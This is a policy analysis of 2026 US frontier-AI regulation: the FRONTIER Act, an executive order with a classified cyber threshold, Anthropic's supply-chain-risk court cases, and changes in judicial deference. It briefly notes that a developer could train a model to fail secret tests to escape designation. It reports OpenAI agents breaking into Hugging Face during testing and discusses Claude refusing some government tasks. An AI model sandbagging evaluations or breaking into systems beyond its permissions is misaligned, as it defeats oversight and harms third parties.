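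### The bills' prospects in December 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received the FRONTIER Act on July 23 and referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By November 29, Trahan had not released the full text of her revisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

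The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses, including Hawley and Blumenthal's. S. 5616 lapsed with the previous Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats now have less reason to accept preemption in return for Republican votes.

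The bill's supporters mostly praise its narrow scope or its oversight of frontier models. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte stresses the bill's focus on the largest developers and the most advanced models. Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calling it a "positive step" because it treats frontier AI as needing dedicated oversight. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The emergency powers in the July text partly address that complaint, but only for risks that officials consider imminent.

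Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a far stricter system. Her framework for a National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company valued at $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would go through tests in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

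A valuation test covers a laboratory as soon as investors expect it to become important, even if it has no revenue and has spent little. But a private company's value is known only when it raises money, and that value can fall below $1 billion while the company's models stay just as dangerous. Congress would also have to vote on individual companies, including some whose AI poses no unusual danger, and the companies' rivals would lobby over every vote.

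## The June 2026 executive order and its classified threshold

President Trump created a federal category of frontier model by executive order seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act reached the House. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process. The order contains no compute threshold, revenue test or casualty figure.

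The nonprofit Protect Democracy says the order uses "a term it does not define" in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over the order's secret records. That is accurate if a definition has to state criteria, since the order instead sets up a procedure and names the officials who run it.

### Who decides, and by when

Trump signed the order on June 2, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order assigned most of the work to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

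| Task | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Help public bodies and operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
| Build the classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting the White House and the Commerce Department's standards institute | August 1 |
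| Design a voluntary framework with developers | The same agencies | August 1 |
| Make the "determination" | The NSA's director, consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others | None of its own |

CISA's deadline for sharing covered frontier models thus fell a month before anyone had to decide which models those were.

The NSA director's role is also slightly unclear. The order mentions determining "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" and assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor takes it to mean that the director decides whether a particular model qualifies, which makes more practical sense because somebody has to apply the threshold. The director may well do both.

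Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered model. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and public release.

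### Why test capability, and why in secret

A capability test suits a cyber risk better than a compute threshold does. Training compute counts all operations, so a model trained mostly on video can use as much as one trained on code, though it will probably be worse at hacking. A smaller model may be better than both after reinforcement learning on security tasks, or with better tools. Evaluators can measure the skill directly by giving a model a copy of a flawed program on a closed network and checking whether its attack works. The result is usually clear, and the test harms nobody. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen is much harder, because evaluators cannot let the novice finish.

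The test does not cover a model that is poor at hacking but very good at designing nerve agents. It also comes late, since a model can cause harm before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were running in a test. A company that uses a model only internally may never plan a release, in which case the 30-day window never starts.

The tests themselves need some secrecy, because developers who know the exact tasks can train on them and change a model's score without much changing its ability. People usually worry that developers will inflate their scores on ordinary benchmarks, but here a company that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail.

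Publishing test tasks can also reveal weaknesses, because a realistic test of finding unknown flaws uses real software, and a task based on an unrepaired flaw would show attackers where to look. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Officials showed similar caution on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The officials did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

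These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. The government could announce that the order covers any model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in common operating systems without human help, without revealing which programs it uses to test this. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls worked this way for decades. Companies could read the thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

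### What developers and outsiders cannot know

A developer may not be able to tell in advance whether the order covers its model, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns. Its own tests are only a rough guide, because a score depends on choices that a secret benchmark hides. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of break-in on 10 per cent of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

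1 − 0.9^*n*

The model's chance of solving such a task is 10 per cent with one attempt, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty. If the threshold were success on half of such tasks, the model would probably reach it with twenty attempts per task but not with five. A developer that doesn't know how many attempts the NSA allows cannot predict whether its model will reach the threshold, even if it knows the model's abilities exactly.

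For foreign developers, Ropes & Gray adds another difficulty: handing a model to an American intelligence agency may raise security concerns at home.

The government can change a classified threshold without a new statute or the public comment period that normally precedes a federal standard, so the threshold need not go out of date as the MTOPS limits did. But outsiders cannot see when it changes or check whether officials treat companies alike. If the NSA designated one company's model in October but not a rival's equally capable model in November, the public could not tell whether the reason was a new threshold, a mistake or favouritism.

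Supercomputer controls left a fuller record than the 2026 order requires. GAO discovered the faulty forecast behind the 190,000 MTOPS limit because the President had to justify the increase to Congress. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role.

A court would also have little to review, because judges usually compare an agency's decision with a public standard and the agency's stated reasons, and a company challenging a designation might have neither. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Since a designation imposes no duty by itself, a judge might also find that the company had suffered no legal injury.

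### How voluntary the framework is

These problems are less serious because submitting a model is voluntary. A company that is unsure can ask, and one that guesses wrong breaks no law and faces no penalty. The concern about fair notice is strongest when the government punishes people for breaking rules they could not have known.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a compulsory licence or preclearance for new models, which is narrower than a ban on mandatory licensing. It does not forbid officials from restricting a model under another law, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers. The administration also gave up very little by including section 3(c) because, as Just Security argues, it could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority.

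Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview limited to a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events as evidence that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's preview, so the criticism does not come only from the administration's usual opponents.

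"Licensing" is a slightly strong word, since OpenAI could have refused the request without breaking the order. But the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market, which gave OpenAI good reason to comply. The threshold was not due for another five weeks, so officials were probably using their own judgement rather than a finished test.

### What became public after August

The White House confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with selected companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies would receive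 the details.

According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has "state-of-the-art" abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

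If that account is right, the framework differs considerably from the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. Four invented models show how.

| Model | Under the order's text | Under the framework as leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, among the best, above the cyber threshold | Covered | Covered |
| Open, with the same abilities | Covered | Excluded |
| Closed, a year behind the best, above the cyber threshold | Covered | Probably excluded |
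| Closed, among the best, weak at hacking but able to help make a pathogen | Not covered | Possibly covered |

Excluding open models is hard to justify on the basis of risk. Nobody can recall released weights, so a review before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one. A voluntary review would not prevent the release, but it could give hospitals and banks time to fix their software.

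Officials described the programme's reach inconsistently. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers. But in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models. The deputy director would not name the participating companies.

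Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. The government replied on October 30 that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. One of the exemptions the government claimed for that document protects classified information, which appears to conflict with the August report that the framework was unclassified, though perhaps only part of it is classified.

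The government does not appear to have publicly designated any model since then. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown. On December 3, officials and six companies set deadlines under a separate voluntary accord, including a year-end deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it doesn't need a threshold for models.

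Smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy almost immediately. Critics feared that Washington was deciding who gets a head start in AI (Nolan, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right also called for publication, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the August preview. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accepts that frontier models need rigorous testing, but argues that an administration with a record of punishing companies should not choose among them in secret.

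A Semafor columnist partly defends the framework. He concedes that secret safety tests inspire little confidence, but thinks the science is too young for officials to certify any model as safe. In his view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair defence of a programme that only informs the government, but a much weaker one if the programme also decides when a company may release a product.

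### If a statute made the designation binding

Congress could not simply attach penalties to the present designation. If developers had to submit covered models before release, they would need to know whether a model was covered before the NSA had tested it. The duty to submit would therefore need a public trigger, and De Mooy suggests a published compute or capability screen followed by classified tests. For example, developers might have to submit every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties starting only after a written designation. It would matter little if the screen caught harmless models, because they would only have to be tested. A small but dangerous model would still go untested unless officials could also require developers to submit models that the screen missed.

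The order allows up to 30 days of access but does not specify what happens after that. The statute would have to, because a company bound by it would need to know whether it could go ahead if it had heard nothing by then.

A company would also need a way to challenge a mistake. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model. A judge and lawyers with security clearances would at least have to see a classified test's threshold and scoring rules, and the model's results. Otherwise nobody outside the government could find out if, for example, the NSA had counted twenty attempts for one company and five for another.

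Finally, Congress would have to reconsider who designates models. The NSA has the expertise to judge a cyberattack, but it also wants access to models for its own work. If designation became binding, the NSA could decide which companies had to give it their models. A civilian agency could make the decision using the NSA's evidence, and GAO could check whether that agency treated similar models alike.

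## Older security laws applied to an AI company

In 2026 the US government acted twice against the AI developer Anthropic under security laws that Congress had not written for frontier AI models. In March the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and excluded its model, Claude, from military work. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days. The supply-chain laws set no thresholds for compute, revenue or casualties, so officials had to fit the company's conduct to much older concepts, such as sabotage.

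### One term, two definitions

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes at once. Both let him exclude a supplier from certain contracts if it presents a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
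| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the department's 2012 instructions, which described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 law is broader, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* also notes.

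If a foreign manufacturer hides a switch in a router so that its government can turn off a radar station, the definitions in § 3252 and § 4713 both cover it. Suppose instead that an American firm sells the military a mapping program and states in the contract that the program will not run for more than 500 users. The firm is not an adversary, so § 3252 doesn't apply. Whether § 4713 applies depends on whether an openly stated restriction can "manipulate" a product. Anthropic's case in Washington depended on the same question.

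### What Anthropic did

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a special version called Claude Gov. The contract terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top-secret facility clearance.

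In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

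Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The company received formal notices under both statutes on March 4.

Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the government's reasons under § 3252 in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, sought an "approval role" in operations, become "increasingly hostile" through the press and questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

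Anthropic disputed much of this account. The "approval role" was an offer to consider exceptions if the department called during an operation. The questioning was a remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

### The California rulings on § 3252

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the President's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27.

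Much of her August decision concerned how Claude works. Two Anthropic executives gave written testimony that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Anthropic can only offer a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone installs it. The government produced no evidence against this and stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might hide a harmful change in a future version.

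Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The argument has some merit, because a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But it applies to every AI supplier, so it cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic. Judge Lin added that concerns about future models were not urgent, because the department decides when to install them.

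She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. The statute also limited Hegseth in other ways:

- He could exclude a company only from sensitive national security systems. The government conceded that no statute authorised his order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.
- He had to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Neither Michael's memorandum nor the letters to Congress described any alternative that the department had considered, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.
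- Department regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before any designation. Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering.

The department admitted procedural errors, and Lin found that they had mattered.

By then government lawyers had already interpreted the designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had in his announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, they told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and that the § 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude as a tool to write software for a national security system.

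Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no notice or chance to respond beforehand. She based the First Amendment finding on the officials' own words about the company's "arrogance" and on their other conduct. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The government was also still discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms without making any public statement.

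### The D.C. Circuit rulings on § 4713

The appeals court in Washington had to decide only whether the § 4713 designation was lawful. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the department reconsidered the designation in early June and upheld it.

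On September 25 the panel ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a quotation it takes from Anthropic's later petition.

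As evidence, the majority cited Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeal record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse a lawful military task.

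Lin found in the California case that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its usage policy, which is only a contract term. That doesn't fully settle this point, because training also shapes what a model will do, and a model can refuse a task even if the contract allows it. The two courts differed mainly over how much evidence that fear requires. Lin wanted some reason to think Anthropic would secretly alter its model and that the department's tests would miss the change. The majority in Washington considered the company's open restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute enough.

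Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The wording partly supports both readings. Congress used "any person" where the older law has "adversary", which suggests that it wanted to cover suppliers who are not enemies. One item in the list, extracting data, doesn't require malice either. Henderson's reading fits the other items better. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious tampering, and "manipulate" ordinarily suggests something underhand. A landlord who bans pets controls how the tenant uses the flat, but few people would say that he manipulates it.

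The majority's reading would also cover almost every supplier that restricts how customers use its product. It arguably covers the mapping program with its limit of 500 users, because the seller controls how the program operates and denies its use to the 501st person. The main limit on the Secretary's power would then be the requirement to find that excluding the seller was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough.

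The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing contract terms, not for its speech. It also found that any failure to give notice was harmless, because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" the decision. This is a weak reason to excuse the lack of a hearing, because the more firmly an official has already decided, the easier it is to show that a hearing would have changed nothing.

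### Where the case stands

The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are compatible on the two definitions, because a company can fall outside a law about adversaries and still be covered by one about any person. The government makes the same point in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), calling the designations "distinct agency actions".

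The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the First and Fifth Amendments are the same in both courts. Part of the difference may be that Lin also reviewed the President's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Both went far beyond choosing another supplier and were much easier to see as punishment.

| Date in 2026 | Law and court | Ruling | Days after Anthropic sued |
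|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | § 3252, California | Designation and both orders suspended | 17 |
| April 8 | § 4713, D.C. Circuit | No suspension, but a faster schedule | 30 |
| August 27 | § 3252, California | Designation and orders unlawful | 171 |
| September 25 | § 4713, D.C. Circuit | Designation lawful, 2–1 | 200 |

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case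 Next?*).

Meanwhile, the § 4713 designation remains in force. The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it, and so can contractors in their other work.

### The export-control suspension of June 2026

The suspension of Anthropic's two models lasted from June 12 to June 30. Export controls usually work through a public list. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce lists goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics, as it had earlier listed supercomputers by speed, and exporters check the list to see whether they need a licence. But the regulations also let Commerce write to a single company and require a licence for a particular product. One ground for such a letter is an "unacceptable risk" that somebody will use the product abroad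 for certain military or weapons purposes. The regulations don't specify how likely that must be, and Commerce need not publish the letter. In August 2022 it used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of its best AI chips to China, about six weeks before it issued a public rule.

A published list commits Commerce to a description that applies to every exporter, so a company can compare its product with a rival's. With a letter to an individual company, Commerce can act within days on secret intelligence, but outsiders may learn of the restriction only if the company discloses it.

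An export licence requirement can also affect sales at home, because American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that sells access to a model online may not know which of its customers are foreign, and it may employ foreign engineers. Withdrawing the model can then be the safest way to comply.

The meaning of "export" could therefore matter as much in a dispute over a model as the meaning of "manipulate" did in the Pentagon case. A customer who types a question into a remote model receives an answer but not a copy of the model. Commerce has said in past advisory opinions that letting customers use software over the internet is not, by itself, an export of that software. To restrict online access to a model, an official would need to explain why the model was different from other software, or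 identify something else that crossed the border, such as controlled technical information in the answers.

A company would struggle to get a judge to consider such questions in time. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which Lin found Hegseth's designation arbitrary. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but both are harder to prove. Even a lawsuit filed on June 12 that moved as fast as the California case would have produced its first ruling on June 29, one day before the suspension ended. If it had taken 28 days, as Anthropic's emergency motion in Washington did, the ruling would have come on July 10. Anthropic's draft bill from October would instead have a judge decide on a suspension.

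### The case for broad security terms

Officials want broad terms partly because they cannot list every threat in advance. When Congress passed § 4713 in 2018, it was not thinking of a product that might refuse a lawful order because of its training. Thayer (2026) defends the designation on this ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company".

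The concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know whether a tool will work, even if its maker has been honest. It justifies buying a different tool, which the department could always do and which Lin's orders expressly allowed. It is a weaker reason for applying a label that Congress first created for saboteurs, or for ordering contractors to avoid the company in their private business.

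The government also has an interest in acting quickly and secretly. Section 4713 lets officials delay notice when national security is urgently at stake, and § 3252 lets them limit what they disclose about a designation. If an intelligence agency learned from a source that a supplier planned to corrupt its next update, warning the supplier could expose the source and speed up the attack.

Neither interest had much to do with Anthropic's case in California. The government filed the entire § 3252 record on the court's public docket, so secrecy had not prevented it from showing the company its reasons. Hegseth announced the designation on social media before his staff had completed the formal findings. He then gave the department up to six months to stop using Claude, which is a long time if the concern was that it might fail during a battle.

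### The case against them

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the D.C. Circuit's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company says the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that can apply to any government supplier. The majority would answer that the Secretary must still make the required findings and defend them in court. That answer would be more convincing if the court had insisted on the statute's procedure for notice and response.

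A power this broad can also be used for other purposes, such as winning a contract negotiation. Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic refused a contract term, and the department kept bargaining after he had made it. Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

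In California, a group of 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage the people who best understand the technology from discussing its risks. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois depend partly on such people, because the laws require large developers to publish their assessments of what their models can do. If a company wrote in its safety framework that its model was unreliable for some military task, and then restricted that use, it would give the Defense Department evidence for a designation under § 4713.

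With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected the central mistake in Michael's memorandum within days by explaining that it had no way to reach a model running on the department's systems. The department could have checked this with its own engineers and cloud providers. Claude was to remain on those systems for up to 180 days anyway, so the department could have waited for the answer.

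## How US courts treat unclear and delegated definitions

Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Defense Department depended on what Congress meant by "adversary" and "otherwise manipulate". Judges face a similar question whenever a company and an agency disagree about an unclear definition. From 1984 to 2024, federal judges often had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. They now have to decide the meaning themselves, unless Congress has given the agency the power to do so.

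### From Chevron to Loper Bright

The older rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution. If Congress had settled the exact point in dispute, the judge applied the statute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge upheld any reasonable reading by the agency, even if she would have read the words differently. This "Chevron deference" rested on the theory that Congress, by leaving a gap, had implicitly asked the expert agency to fill it.

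The Supreme Court abandoned that theory in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case fishing companies brought over a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The majority reasoned that many or most ambiguities in statutes may be unintentional, so an ambiguity is poor evidence that Congress wanted an agency to resolve it. Judges must now find the best reading of the statute themselves. Under an older rule known as Skidmore deference, they may still consider the agency's view, but only as far as its reasoning persuades them. An interpretation that the agency adopted soon after the statute passed and never changed is more persuasive than a late or shifting one.

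Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) quotes the majority's statement that some statutes "expressly delegate" the authority to give meaning to a particular term. Others let an agency fill in details, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate". The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2024) gives the example of a health insurance law that requires a cabinet secretary to issue regulations that "define the dependents" certain coverage must extend to. If an insurer challenged the definition, a judge would check that the secretary had stayed within the statute and reasoned sensibly, but not whether another definition was better, because the statute is best read as leaving that choice to the secretary.

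Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that courts would now "play a commanding role" in questions such as which rules will constrain AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers this somewhat overstated, since Congress can still direct an agency to define "frontier model". The uncertain cases are those where an agency claims that Congress gave it this power by implication. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* says agencies may lose more often in the lower courts, but judges could soften the change by giving more weight to agencies' reasoning or by finding delegations more readily. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, list how courts should police such delegations among the questions the Supreme Court left open.

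### The small electric motor

A dispute over electric motors shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In March 2010, the Energy Department set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a trade group, sued, arguing that many of these motors were too powerful to count as "small".

The statute defined a small electric motor as a "NEMA general purpose" motor of a certain type, "built in a two-digit frame number series" under a standard that NEMA had published in 1987. A frame number is the height of the shaft above the motor's feet, in inches, multiplied by 16, so a size 56 frame has a shaft height of 3.5 inches. The same publication contained performance tables that separated small motors from medium ones by power. For one common design, a 0.75-horsepower motor was small and a 1-horsepower motor was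 medium. A 2-horsepower motor of that design in a size 56 frame was therefore small by its dimensions but medium by its power, and Congress had not clearly chosen between the two measures.

In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the department's rule by two votes to one. The majority noted that the definition mentioned the 1987 standard only in its clause about frames, and that Congress had written explicit horsepower limits for other motors in the same act. NEMA relied on a congressional committee's report that described the motors as having "less than one horsepower", but the court refused to let a single sentence in a report settle the matter. It also gave NEMA's interpretation no special weight, although NEMA had written the standard.

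Under Chevron, the department only had to show that the definition did not unambiguously exclude the larger motors. Agencies could still fail to meet this lenient standard. For example, the D.C. Circuit (2013) rejected the same department's attempt to treat decorative fireplaces as "direct heating equipment" under the same energy law.

If the motor dispute arose for the first time today, a judge would begin by asking whether Congress had let the department define the term. The statute directs the department to prescribe standards for small electric motors but doesn't mention defining them. The department could argue that one power implies the other, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says this argument would probably be less likely to succeed than the Chevron argument was in 2011. If the department lacked the power to define the term, the judge would choose the better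 of the two readings.

The department would still have its points about the clauses and the missing horsepower limit. But NEMA's arguments would count for more, because it would no longer have to show that the statute allowed only one answer. The department itself had agreed that the 1987 standard applied to "all facets" of the definition, and in 2007 it had observed that the standard identified small induction motors as those of up to 1 horsepower. It had first interpreted the definition in 2006, fourteen years after Congress wrote it. These facts would make its view less persuasive under Skidmore. The department might win anyway, though with much less confidence than before. (The 2010 rule itself is probably safe, because the Supreme Court said that overruling Chevron did not by itself reopen earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions.)

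The court would have thrown out the whole rule if the disputed motors had fallen outside the definition, because the department had justified the standards with calculations that included those motors. An agency that reads a definition of frontier models too broadly could likewise lose its rule even for models that clearly fit the definition.

### Lowering a compute threshold

If a federal agency tried in 2028 to regulate models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, its chances of success would depend on how Congress had worded the statute.

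| Invented statute | Under Chevron | Since Loper Bright |
|---|---|---|
| Covers models trained with "more than 10^26 operations" | The agency loses | The agency loses |
| Also covers models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much, with no express power to define | The agency probably wins if its estimate is reasonable | Uncertain |
| Orders the agency to "define, and thereafter update" the technical conditions | The agency wins if its choice is reasonable | The same, within any limits Congress set |

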